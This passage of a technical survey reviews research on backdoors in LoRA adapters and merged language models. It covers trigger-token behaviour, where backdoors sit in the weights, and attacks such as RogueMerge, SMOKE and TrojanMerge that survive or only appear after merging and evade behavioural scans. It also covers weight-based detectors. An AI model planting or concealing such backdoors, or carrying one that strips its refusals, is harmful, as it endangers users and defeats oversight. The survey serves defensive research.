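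When trained on the same kind of data, Llama 3.2 1B's two strongest adapters instead responded to "per", the ordinary word at the start of the trigger phrase. Phrases beginning with a lower-case "per" activated the backdoor about 90% to 96% of the time, whether or not they mentioned an RFC, while phrases that didn't begin with those letters did so only 6% to 10% of the time. A nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory", which Lelle included as a control, worked 85% to 90% of the time, because Llama splits that word into pieces and the first piece is "per". The trigger written in capitals worked only 5% to 8% of the time. The last two results each come from a single phrase, but together they support the idea that the adapters were matching a token rather than meaning.

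The pattern also depends on the trigger. Lelle trained three more adapters on the 1.5B Qwen model with a longer phrase, made mostly of common words and written to look like an administrator's authorization. With 25 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 79%. Lelle then tested variations of the phrase on one of these adapters. The exact phrase had a success rate of 82%. Replacing the verb or the code at the end lowered the rate only to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Unrelated phrases had almost no effect. This backdoor does not seem to have depended on any single word, perhaps because the phrase contained no rare word for it to depend on.

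The rule that backdoors attach to one token has been shown for only one trigger phrase on two small models. Lelle's preprint has a single author, covers one classification task, and doesn't explain why the backdoor attached to the rare word in Qwen and the common one in Llama. It does show that the same poisoning can produce different rules in two base models. The resulting weight changes may also differ, which could be one reason the statistic that best detected the Qwen adapters failed on the Llama ones.

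### Where in the adapter the backdoor sits

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. An adapter can modify the matrices in either part or both, so researchers can ask which modifications the backdoor needs.

Liu and colleagues removed one kind of matrix at a time from the poisoned maths adapter and tested what was left. Without its feed-forward weights, the adapter mentioned the planted brand in 35% of triggered answers, down from 92.5%. Removing any one of the four kinds of attention matrix left the rate between 75% and 95%. Removing the feed-forward weights didn't lower the maths score, and the team concluded that the backdoor and the task may be naturally separate.

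That conclusion seems too strong, because deleting the feed-forward weights removes much more of the adapter than deleting one kind of attention matrix. If the adapter has the same rank everywhere, the feed-forward weights make up about 58% of its parameters in Llama-2-7B, and each kind of attention matrix only about 10%. Deleting all the attention weights at once would have been a fairer comparison. The backdoor that produced negative answers was also less concentrated in the feed-forward weights. Removing them raised the positivity score from 32 to 69, but removing only the value matrices, one kind of attention matrix, raised it to 63. The clean adapter scored 76.

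In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues found a larger difference between the effects of deleting feed-forward weights and other weights in adapters they trained only on a backdoor. For a backdoor that produced negative answers, deleting the feed-forward weights reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%, while deleting any of the others left it at 100%.

Lelle used a more precise method called activation patching, which leaves the adapter's weights alone and replaces some of the intermediate numbers (activations) that the model computes while reading an input. It works as follows:

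1. Run the model with a clean adapter on an injection that contains the trigger, and save the output of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers.
2. Run the model with the poisoned adapter on the same input, but replace the output of those matrices with the saved values. Everything after that point uses the replaced values.
3. Check the answer. If the model now labels the text as an injection, the replaced values carried something the backdoor needed.
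4. Repeat this for other inputs, and then for the next group of four layers, until the groups have covered the whole model.

Lelle patched 30 inputs, using one clean and one poisoned adapter for the 1.5B Qwen model. Before patching, the backdoor worked on 22 of the 30. Patching the "down" projection in layers 18 to 21 had the biggest effect, reducing this to 1. The down projection is the last of the three matrices in the feed-forward part, and it writes that part's result back into the model's running state. Patching the "gate" projection, which comes earlier in the feed-forward part, reduced the number to 3 at best, and patching the value projection in the attention part reduced it to 14 at best.

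These results point to the feed-forward parts of the middle and later layers, but they don't show that the backdoor is stored in the down projection. That matrix comes last, so replacing its output also erases whatever the earlier feed-forward matrices contributed in those layers. Replacing it would probably have the larger effect even if the poisoning had mainly changed the gate projection. Lelle found a hint of this in the weights, where the average change to the gate projection was 2.9% larger in poisoned adapters than in clean ones, compared with 1.9% for the down projection.

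The evidence against a role for attention is even weaker. Lelle patched only one of the four attention projections, and this cut successful attacks by more than a third, from 22 to 14 out of 30. The starting rate is also odd, because the same adapter had let through all 60 injections in the main test. Lelle attributes the difference to the smaller sample, but an adapter that succeeds on all 60 inputs would succeed on any 30 of them, so the inputs or the procedure must have differed.

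A backdoor doesn't need the feed-forward weights. For the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues also used mixed data to train adapters that modified only two kinds of attention matrix and had no feed-forward weights. Their backdoors worked at least 99.8% of the time on average, and the adapters scored about as well on the commonsense tasks as ones that covered every kind of matrix. A defender who looked only at feed-forward weights would find nothing to inspect in such a file.

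## Experiments on backdoors in merged models

Those experiments used the adapters exactly as their makers had trained them. Merging weakens a backdoor because the merging coefficient scales down all the weight changes a model contributes, including those that carry the backdoor. Researchers call this dilution.

Suppose a model gives the hidden output when it is pushed at least 3 units in that direction, and the attacker's ingredient pushes 5 units when it meets the trigger. The backdoor works in the ingredient on its own. With a merge coefficient of 0.3, the ingredient pushes only 1.5 units, so the backdoor fails. The coefficient would have to be at least 0.6 for the backdoor to work.

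This is a linear approximation. Real networks aren't linear, so halving a weight difference doesn't exactly halve its effect. The other ingredients also push the output one way or the other, so a slightly better version is

total push ≈ λ × 5 + push from the other ingredients

where λ is the coefficient of the attacker's ingredient. If the other models have learned to answer similar inputs correctly, their push may well be negative.

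### Merging as a defence

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed using dilution as a defense. A defender who distrusts a model averages its weights with those of other models that perform the same kind of task. With n models, plain averaging gives every task vector a coefficient of 1/n. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as they don't carry the same one.

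The main tests used BERT-base, a small, older language model, fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Arora and colleagues made five backdoored versions, each with a different kind of trigger and with 20% of the training data poisoned. The backdoors worked 95% of the time on average. Averaging all five models with one clean model reduced this to 23%. That is close to the best possible result, since the clean model alone scored 18% by misclassifying some of the inputs anyway. Accuracy on clean inputs didn't fall. TIES worked about as well as plain averaging. The same defence also worked about as well on LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

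The defender in that test had models trained on the same dataset. In a harder test, the clean partners came from other collections of reviews:

| Clean partners | Coefficient | Attack success, rare-word trigger | Attack success, inserted-sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8% | 72.9% |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0% | 23.9% |
| Any two of them | 1/3 | 22–54% | 6–31% |
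| All three | 1/4 | 13.1% | 5.1% |

Attack success falls as the coefficient falls, as the dilution argument predicts. But in the first three rows, which have the same coefficient, attack success with the inserted-sentence trigger ranges from 24% to 99%. The choice of partner model evidently matters a great deal, and merging a backdoored model with one clean model may give no protection.

Training time also affects whether a backdoor survives merging. When Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine passes through the data and the clean model for three, 67% of attacks still succeeded after the merge, far more than in their other combinations. Longer training usually produces a longer task vector, so the backdoored model may have influenced the merged weights more than the clean one did.

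### Image classifiers and prepared ingredients

None of the attackers in those tests expected a merge. *BadMerging*, the early attack on image classifiers, was a response to exactly this problem.

Pawlak and colleagues later put BadMerging through a severe test by merging one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones for the same task, each with a coefficient of 0.1. In the arithmetic above, an ingredient would need a push of 30 units for its backdoor to survive this merge. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, an ordinary backdoor succeeded 0.3% of the time after merging, and the BadMerging one 84%. On CIFAR-100, another image dataset, the figures were 0.2% and 27%.

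A stronger push is only part of the explanation. Pawlak and colleagues found that BadMerging's triggers exploit weaknesses already in the base model, and that such triggers can work even on a merge of only clean models. All the merged models share the same base, so merging doesn't dilute its weaknesses. Weight comparison misses these weaknesses because it subtracts the base. The part of the backdoor that remains in the weight difference could therefore be smaller than the attack success rate suggests.

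*LoBAM* (2024) reports that BadMerging's success rate dropped by 40% to 68% when the attacker trained the ingredient model with LoRA, perhaps because LoRA changes the weights so little. It presents an attack that compensates by amplifying the malicious part of the weight change. Defenders have responded with other merging methods, such as merging within a restricted subspace of the weights (*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, 2024).

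### Backdoor vectors

Pawlak and colleagues also gave a name to the part of a weight difference that the defender would most like to see:

backdoor vector = backdoored fine-tune − clean fine-tune for the same task

Because the base model cancels out, adding the backdoor vector to the clean model gives the backdoored model exactly, and subtracting it from the backdoored model gives back the clean one. When Pawlak and colleagues added the vector to a clean model with a gradually increasing coefficient, attack success rose steeply while accuracy stayed about the same. A backdoor vector therefore behaves much like the task vector of a legitimate task. One attack's vector can also strengthen another attack. This effect was strong when the attacks' triggers differed only in the random seed or in their position in the image, and weaker when the attacks had different target labels or tasks.

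Computing the exact backdoor vector requires a clean version of the suspect model, which defenders rarely have. Pawlak and colleagues instead had the defender plant a simple backdoor triggered by a white square, compute its vector and subtract that from the merged model. If different backdoors share a direction, this should also weaken an unknown one. The method partly worked against BadMerging, reducing the attack's success rate from 84% to 67% on the ImageNet task and from 27% to 21% on CIFAR-100, with less than half a percentage point of accuracy lost. Against a strengthened attack that combined several backdoor vectors, the success rate barely fell, from 99.99% to 99.83% on ImageNet and from 97% to 95% on CIFAR-100.

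Part of the evidence for a shared direction is that the average cosine between BadMerging vectors was 0.60 to 0.72, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for an ordinary attack. However, when the same clean model is subtracted from two other models, both differences contain its random variation. If all three models vary equally and independently, this alone produces a cosine of 0.5, even with no common backdoor structure. So if the vectors in a comparison share a clean model, only the excess over 0.5 is evidence of a shared direction.

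The strengthened backdoor vectors were also more concentrated in a few weights, scoring 0.52 to 0.55 on the sparsity scale, compared with about 0.33 for plain ones. Preparing a backdoor for merging may therefore leave a more distinctive mark in the weights. However, these scores describe the backdoor vector alone, and in a published ingredient the weight changes from the genuine task would partly hide this mark. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to language models.

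### Language models that write text

Merge Hijacking, a 2025 attack, extended backdoors that survive merging to language models, but mainly for classification and fixed outputs. A chat model is a harder target than a classifier because it produces its answer token by token instead of choosing one label, and one wrong token can spoil the rest.

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Llama-3-8B, one each for instruction following, maths, multilingual questions and medical questions, using 20,000 examples per copy, and then merged them. The attacker supplied the instruction-following model without knowing what the other models were or how they would be merged. The backdoor was meant to make the merged model write a fixed web address whenever the trigger appeared.

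Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data with two older attacks and with RogueMerge, which prepares the ingredient for merges whose details the attacker doesn't know. Before merging, the older attacks and the ordinary backdoor worked 100% of the time. The table gives attack success after merging, first on prompts like those in the attacker's own training data and then on prompts from other tasks:

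| Merging method | Ordinary fine-tuning | Merge Hijacking | LoBAM | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 13% / 39% | 100% / 99% |
| TIES | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 26% / 70% | 100% / 99% |
| DELLA | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 45% / 74% | 100% / 100% |
| AIM | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 25% | 100% / 99% |

DELLA drops entries of the task vectors with a probability that depends on each entry's size, and AIM rescales weights based on the model's internal activations.

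The drop from 100% to 0% is partly due to the measure, which counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact address. If an address took ten tokens and each had an 80% chance of being right after merging, the whole address would be right only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. A backdoor with a looser goal, such as making the model sound negative about a politician, might not disappear so completely.

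The LoBAM backdoor partly survived merging, but the poor performance of its ingredient model would probably expose it. On instruction following, the task it was supposed to be good at, that model reached 71% of the base model's score, while a clean fine-tune reached 226% and the RogueMerge ingredient 232%. Merges that included the RogueMerge ingredient even did slightly better on the genuine tasks than all-clean merges. The backdoor presumably didn't cause this improvement, since RogueMerge also trains the model to stay useful after merging. But a user who picks ingredients by benchmark score would have good reason to pick the RogueMerge one.

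RogueMerge was less reliable on Qwen models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, its backdoor worked on 73% of prompts like the attacker's own and 89% of prompts from other tasks. On a newer Qwen3 model, it worked on 79% overall. On IBM's Granite-3.3-8B, it worked on 100%. The backdoor also usually worked when the attacker guessed the wrong base model. Its success rate fell only from 99% to 84% when the other models in the merge came from a version of Llama-3 with further training on astronomy.

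To test the effect of adding more ingredients, Zhang and colleagues used one meant instead to make the merged model answer harmful requests without a trigger. Its success rate fell from 88% to 64% as the number of merged tasks rose to five, so merging again diluted the attack, but far too little to make the model safe. The attack also remained effective at every coefficient tested from 0.25 to 0.4, a common range in practice. Capping the length of each task vector could remove the backdoor, but it considerably weakened the merged model's skills.

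The zeros for Merge Hijacking depend on the setting. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the attack so that the trigger would make a chat model answer harmful requests. The backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B still worked 93% of the time after plain addition with one other model. With two other models, it worked 7% of the time under plain addition and 92% under TIES. They kept the merging coefficient at 1 throughout, so dilution in the narrow sense can't explain the drop. The second added model must have counteracted the backdoor, and TIES may have removed much of that effect by discarding small and conflicting entries.

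An attacker can avoid the uncertainty by doing the merging. In the LoRATK experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor adapter once and merged it with several existing task adapters, and the merged adapters kept both the backdoor and the useful skill. Dilution is hardly an obstacle here because the attacker chooses the coefficients and can test each merged adapter before uploading it.

### Backdoors that appear only after merging

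The threshold that makes dilution an effective defense can also help an attacker. If a backdoor needs 3 units to work, two ingredients that each supply 2 units are harmless on their own, but added together at full strength they supply 4, which is enough.

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented MergeBackdoor, an attack in which several models look harmless separately but form a backdoored model once merged. The attacker has to control all of the models being merged, which Chen and colleagues consider less realistic. A user would have to pick exactly the attacker's models, although the attacker could encourage this by publishing them as a matching set.

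Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, needed two cooperating ingredients for their attack, TrojanMerge. It uses no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor. The merged model simply stops refusing harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested it on 520 such requests:

| Share of harmful requests answered | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ingredient, before and after tampering | 3% → 26% | 1% → 23% | 25% → 23% |
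| Second ingredient, before and after tampering | 8% → 29% | 2% → 3% | 22% → 26% |
| Merge of the two clean ingredients | 2% | 3% | 24% |
| Merge of the two altered ingredients | 72% | 81% | 85% |

The merged models are clearly unsafe, but Li and colleagues overstate how harmless the ingredient models look. After the tampering, three of the six answered at least 20 percentage points more harmful requests, which an ordinary safety test would detect. They also lost general knowledge, and one Mistral ingredient fell from 64% to 48% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The attack also depended on the merge settings. It had little effect when the overall coefficient was 0.4 or less, and its success rate on Mistral dropped to 47% when one ingredient received 90% of the weight. Where Li and colleagues didn't specify the merging settings, they searched for the most harmful ones, so the main results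 are closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would get.

SMOKE, the attack that Chen and colleagues developed, removes the need for cooperating ingredients. The attacker publishes one model, advertised as a specialist in refusing harmful requests, and the victim merges it with honest models that the attacker has never seen. In the tests, these were models for coding, multilingual use and similar purposes. Chen and colleagues used 120 harmful requests that had played no part in the attacker's training:

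| Base model | Ingredient alone, with trigger | Merged with one other model, with trigger | Merged with two others, with trigger | Merged, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 91–93% | 93–94% | 8–18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 86–88% | 88–89% | 3–4% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 95–96% | 93–95% | 0% |

The ranges cover plain addition, TIES and DARE. Any answer without a listed refusal phrase counts as a success. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether the answers were harmful, the success rates with the trigger fell to 72–86%, and the rate for the ingredient alone stayed at 0%.

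The advertised skill is genuine. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the ingredient got a perfect score on a standard safety benchmark, and adding it to a merge of clean models raised the merge's score from 74% to 83%. A user who checked the merged model with that benchmark would conclude that the new ingredient had made it safer. The merge's coding score fell from 78% to 72%, but people expect merging to cause some losses like this.

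Chen and colleagues explain the attack geometrically. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in space, and a boundary separates the models that refuse a triggered request from those that answer it. If the other models' task vectors can shift the weights by at most a distance ρ, the ingredient must lie on the refusing side and within ρ of the boundary for the merge to move it across.

In the units used earlier, such an ingredient might supply 2.8 of the 3 units needed, with the merge adding the rest. This is hard for the attacker to arrange because an unknown partner could just as easily lower the total. Weaker versions of SMOKE, each lacking one part of the preparation, reached at most 12.5% after merging, so honest training seems unlikely to produce such an ingredient by accident.

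The main SMOKE tests used a coefficient of 1, so they involved no dilution in the strict sense. With one partner and a coefficient of 0.4 on Qwen-3.5-9B, the backdoor still worked 92% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried the defence that Arora and colleagues had proposed, plain averaging:

| Models averaged | Coefficient | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 88% |
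| 4 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 6 or 7 | 0.17 or 0.14 | 0% |

Averaging defeats this attack if the user has at least four or five compatible models and is willing to give each of them so little weight. But it also dilutes the skills that people usually merge models to gain. When seven models were merged with a coefficient of 1 each, the result answered 93% of harmful requests even without the trigger. The merge itself had destroyed the refusals, so the backdoor made no difference.

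Changes other than merging can also activate this backdoor. After a short round of safety fine-tuning, the Qwen ingredient answered 96% of triggered requests. Storing the Llama ingredient's weights at lower precision, which people routinely do to save memory, raised its rate to 92%, though it then also answered 73% of requests without the trigger. A light round of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions left the Llama ingredient's rate at 1%. Because some weight changes activate the backdoor and others don't, a clean test result for one version of a file may not hold for a modified version.

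### When to scan

Chen and colleagues ran a detector called BEAT on the models before and after merging. BEAT doesn't inspect weights. It examines each incoming request by joining it to a fixed harmful question and measuring how much the model's response to that question changes. If the request contains a working trigger, a question that the model would normally refuse suddenly gets an answer. The test used 100 harmful requests with the trigger and 100 without it, and the AUC shows how well BEAT told them apart:

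| | Base model | Ingredient | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The trigger does nothing in the ingredient, so no behavioural test could do better than guessing in the middle column, though Chen and colleagues present that result as the backdoor evading detection. In the first column, two of the clean base models had AUCs above 0.7, even though they have no backdoor either. With 100 requests of each type, chance would rarely move the AUC more than about 0.08 from 0.5, so BEAT was probably reacting to the trigger's odd wording.

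ConfGuard, a detector that looks for suspiciously confident output, showed the same pattern. Its F1 score was 0 on all three ingredients and between 0.78 and 0.87 on the merged models. F1 combines the share of triggered requests the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

A behavioural scan therefore has to be run after the merge, and again after every later merge, compression or round of fine-tuning, because each of these changes the weights. BEAT, however, did well on the merged models because the researchers sent it requests containing the trigger. It can protect a model in use by blocking such requests as they arrive, but it can't certify a model in advance unless someone happens to try the right phrase.

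Weight comparison, unlike behavioural testing, may work best before merging. A merge-activated backdoor is inactive in the ingredient, but the attacker's preparation is already in the ingredient's weights, since the honest partners can't have supplied it. In principle, comparing weights before merging could therefore reveal something that no behavioural test could. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the task vectors in their merges, the RogueMerge ingredient didn't stand out. After merging, the weight difference contains changes from several genuine tasks instead of one, so the backdoor is even better hidden.

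Unlike a hub, the person doing the merge has access to all the ingredients at once. If the merged model behaves suspiciously, they can rebuild it several times, leaving out a different ingredient each time. With five ingredients, this takes five extra merges and no training. If the behaviour disappears when one ingredient is missing, that ingredient is the natural suspect. However, if two ingredients are designed to produce the attack together, as in TrojanMerge, leaving out either one might stop it. None of these studies tested this procedure, and it only helps once something has visibly gone wrong.

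Wang and colleagues call for security checks along the whole merging pipeline. A hub can only check uploaded files, and many merged models never leave their maker's computer, so the user has to do the final check on those models.

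## Detectors trained on collections of clean and poisoned adapters

One way to check adapters without running them is to train many clean and poisoned adapters and fit a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. The classifier can then score a new adapter even if its trigger is unknown. But it will use any difference between the two groups, whether or not the backdoor caused it, so its accuracy means little unless the groups were otherwise alike.

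### PEFTGuard and its benchmark

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 5,900 clean and 7,400 poisoned adapters, to train their detector, PEFTGuard. The adapters are for seven language models, an image classifier and a model that answers questions about pictures. A setting is one combination of base model, dataset, attack, adapter type and rank, and most settings have 250 clean and 250 poisoned adapters. The poisoning rate is 5% throughout, and within a setting every poisoned adapter has the same kind of trigger and the same goal.

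PEFTGuard reads two of the four kinds of attention matrix. The query and key matrices determine which parts of the text a position draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result back into the model's running state. PEFTGuard normally uses the query and value matrices, as follows:

1. Multiply B by A to get the weight difference of each query and value matrix.
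2. Stack these weight differences. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so this gives 64 grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 1.07 billion numbers in total.
3. Pass the stack through a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the grids and shrinks them.
4. Feed the result to an ordinary neural network that labels the adapter clean or poisoned.

Multiplying B by A gives adapters of every rank the same shape, so one classifier can read them all.

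For each setting, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the adapters and tested it on the remaining 20%, usually 50 clean and 50 poisoned. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100%, and the AUC was at least 0.98. Results were about as good on other base models and other types of adapter. In one setting, the classifier reached 97% accuracy with only 100 training adapters.

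When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with averaging over regions of the grids, accuracy fell to 50% and the AUC to 0.74. The useful evidence is probably in fine patterns that averaging removes.

Reading every number takes a lot of memory and time. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) needed about 4 gigabytes of memory to represent one Llama-2-7B adapter in this form, and would have needed about 3.3 terabytes to hold all 850 of their training adapters at once. They trained PEFTGuard for a day and completed almost three passes through the data.

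### Five statistics for each matrix

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce an adapter to twenty numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Four of the five depend on singular values. Any matrix is a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are the strengths of these pieces, listed from largest to smallest. A rank-16 weight difference has at most 16 nonzero singular values, and a computer can find them from a 16 by 16 matrix without building the full product BA.

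The five statistics are:

- **Largest singular value:** σ₁, the strength of the strongest piece.
- **Frobenius norm:** √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), the overall size of the weight difference.
- **Top share:** σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), the strongest piece's share of the total.
- **Entropy:** −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the i-th piece. It is low when a few pieces dominate and high when the pieces are about equally strong.
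- **Kurtosis:** the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

Here are the first four for two small examples whose singular values both add up to 7:

| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Top share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.36 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
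| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 3.61 | 0.29 | 1.35 |

The first example has one dominant direction, which a simple backdoor might produce. With four values, the top share is lowest (0.25) and the entropy is highest (1.39) when all four are equal.

Doubling a weight difference doubles its largest singular value and its norm but leaves the other three statistics unchanged. Those three were the better indicators in the experiments. On their own, they had average AUCs between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the base model, while the two that measure size had averages between 0.57 and 0.65.

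The detector combines the twenty numbers by logistic regression. It rescales each number by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, multiplies it by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The detector classifies an adapter as poisoned if its score is above a threshold. For each base model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, setting aside a fifth of them to choose the threshold. They then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It made no mistakes on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B or Gemma-2-2B. The first version of their paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only the Llama model and reported 97% accuracy with fewer than 2% false positives.

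A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a troublesome false positive rate. If the actual rate were 5.8%, the detector would have a 5% chance of this result.

The adapters were also unusual because, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe them, they modified only the attention matrices of layer 21, while most adapters modify every layer. They chose that layer because clean and poisoned adapters were much easier to separate there than in early layers. On their combined measure of separability, which runs from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. The whole backdoor in such an adapter has to fit in the four matrices that the detector reads, whereas an ordinary adapter could spread it over dozens of layers.

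Z-PEFT, developed by Pitzalis and colleagues, keeps more of the adapter's structure. It splits each query and value matrix into the parts that belong to separate attention heads, the units that process attention in parallel. It computes 16 statistics for every head in every layer, including the eight largest singular values, and applies logistic regression to them. Its input is about 21,800 times smaller than PEFTGuard's. Training took half an hour, most of it spent computing the statistics.

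Z-PEFT reached an AUC of 0.9986 and an accuracy of 97.9% on a mixture of PADBench settings that it had seen in training. The accuracy is slightly inflated because Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a real defender wouldn't know.

They also tested a reduced version of the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on PADBench, with five statistics from one layer instead of twenty. Even when it was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUCs on three of the news-classification attacks were only 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64. The full detector might do better because it keeps the attention matrices separate, but the five statistics can miss backdoors even from an attack the detector was trained on.

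### The spread of norms

Lelle tested 19 statistics to find one that would separate clean from poisoned prompt-injection classifiers. An adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B modifies 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each matrix's weight difference by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry and makes large and small matrices comparable. The standard deviation of these 196 values separated the classifiers best.

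A simplified example shows why the spread might work better than the average. Suppose half the matrices have a normalised norm of 1.7 and half have 2.4, so the average is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.35. If poisoning raises the larger values by 3%, to 2.472, the average rises by less than 2%, but the standard deviation rises by 10%, to 0.386. In Lelle's adapters, the feed-forward matrices had larger normalised norms than the attention matrices on average, and poisoning increased them more, so the spread widened in the same way.

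Across 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, the AUC was 1.000, which is unlikely to be luck. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would have a 1 in 46,376 chance of ranking all four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones. After allowing for 19 candidate statistics and for separation in either direction, the chance is still below 1 in 1,000, if the adapters count as independent.

The separation was narrow, however, with clean adapters ranging from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. Lelle describes the gap between the groups as roughly ten times the spread of the clean group, but these figures put it at about a third of the clean range. Lelle also set the threshold at the highest clean value and measured the detector's performance on the same adapters. With four clean adapters, the next clean one has a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding that threshold.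 The experiment gives good evidence that poisoning changed the norms in this setting, but it can't establish a useful false positive rate.

Lelle also found that measures of how strongly a few directions dominate did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and concluded that the backdoor was not concentrated in a few strong directions. Entropy did better, with AUCs of 0.81 across all matrices and 0.92 across the feed-forward ones, and it was lower in poisoned adapters, which suggests some concentration after all. Entropy was informative in both studies, but top share worked much better for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, possibly because the backdoors produced different kinds of output. Their poisoned adapters produced a variation on the word "hacked", which a clean adapter would not be trained to produce. Lelle's produced "benign", one of the two labels that every adapter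 for the task learns. A new output may need its own strong direction, while a backdoor that only switches labels could reuse the task's existing directions. But the adapters also differed in which layers and matrices they modified, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Methods that need no poisoned adapters

A trained classifier needs labelled examples of the attacks it is supposed to recognise. Some recent methods instead analyse the strongest directions in a weight difference to determine what those directions do.

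*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses weight differences to monitor a running model. In each layer, the method takes the two matrices that write the attention and feed-forward outputs back into the model's running state. It computes the weight difference for each matrix and keeps the 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per layer. As the model processes ordinary requests, the method records how closely the model's internal state aligns with each direction. It flags a later request if the alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

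After n ordinary requests, the chance that the newest one set a new maximum or minimum for a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the chance that it did so for at least one, which is the expected false positive rate, is at most about 2t/n. This rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic, provided that the traffic stays similar.

In nine setups with backdoors that bypass a model's refusals, the method detected 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false positives below 1%. This is good evidence that a backdoor can show up in the strongest directions of a weight difference. However, the method checks requests rather than files, so it can't establish that an adapter is safe before use.

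Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the directions into words instead. They took the four strongest output directions of each matrix, estimated how a small push in each direction would change the model's final state, and ranked the whole vocabulary by how much the push favoured each word. A singular vector has no natural sign, so they did this for each direction and its opposite, giving 16 ranked lists per layer.

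The tests used five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model talk about whales. A LoRA version of one backdoor brought the total to six models, and each had a second version trained to show no trace on ordinary prompts, which made 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best form of the method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it among many ordinary ones. For this reason, they describe the ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

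A language model can help check a weight difference for a backdoor. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) wrote a script that lists, on one page, the words a weight difference affects most and how often clean fine-tunes affect the same words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short description of what the fine-tune was supposed to change. The backdoor made a small coding model, Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to the wrong address.

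GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2% (95% upper bound 4.1%). The large number of clean models makes this estimate much firmer than those from the adapter experiments. A simple script that looked for unexpected words in web addresses caught as many backdoors from the same pages but raised 26 false alarms.

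When the description of the intended change explicitly allowed the new address, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the same 47 models. None of the trained classifiers can determine whether the user asked for the behaviour, because a weight difference doesn't contain that information.

The method caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters modified only attention matrices, so the half of the page that describes changes to the feed-forward part of the last layer was empty. The telltale word appeared on only 7 of the 48 pages. Bulut designed the page for full fine-tunes, so a page designed for adapters might do better.

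### What the classifiers may have recognised

A detector can score perfectly by recognising something that merely accompanies the poisoning, most obviously a difference in task data. If all the clean adapters were trained on maths problems and all the poisoned ones on film reviews, a classifier could separate them without detecting any backdoor. PADBench avoids this by using the same task data for both groups in each setting. Lelle does the same, and three of the four clean adapters in that study also share their random seeds with poisoned ones.

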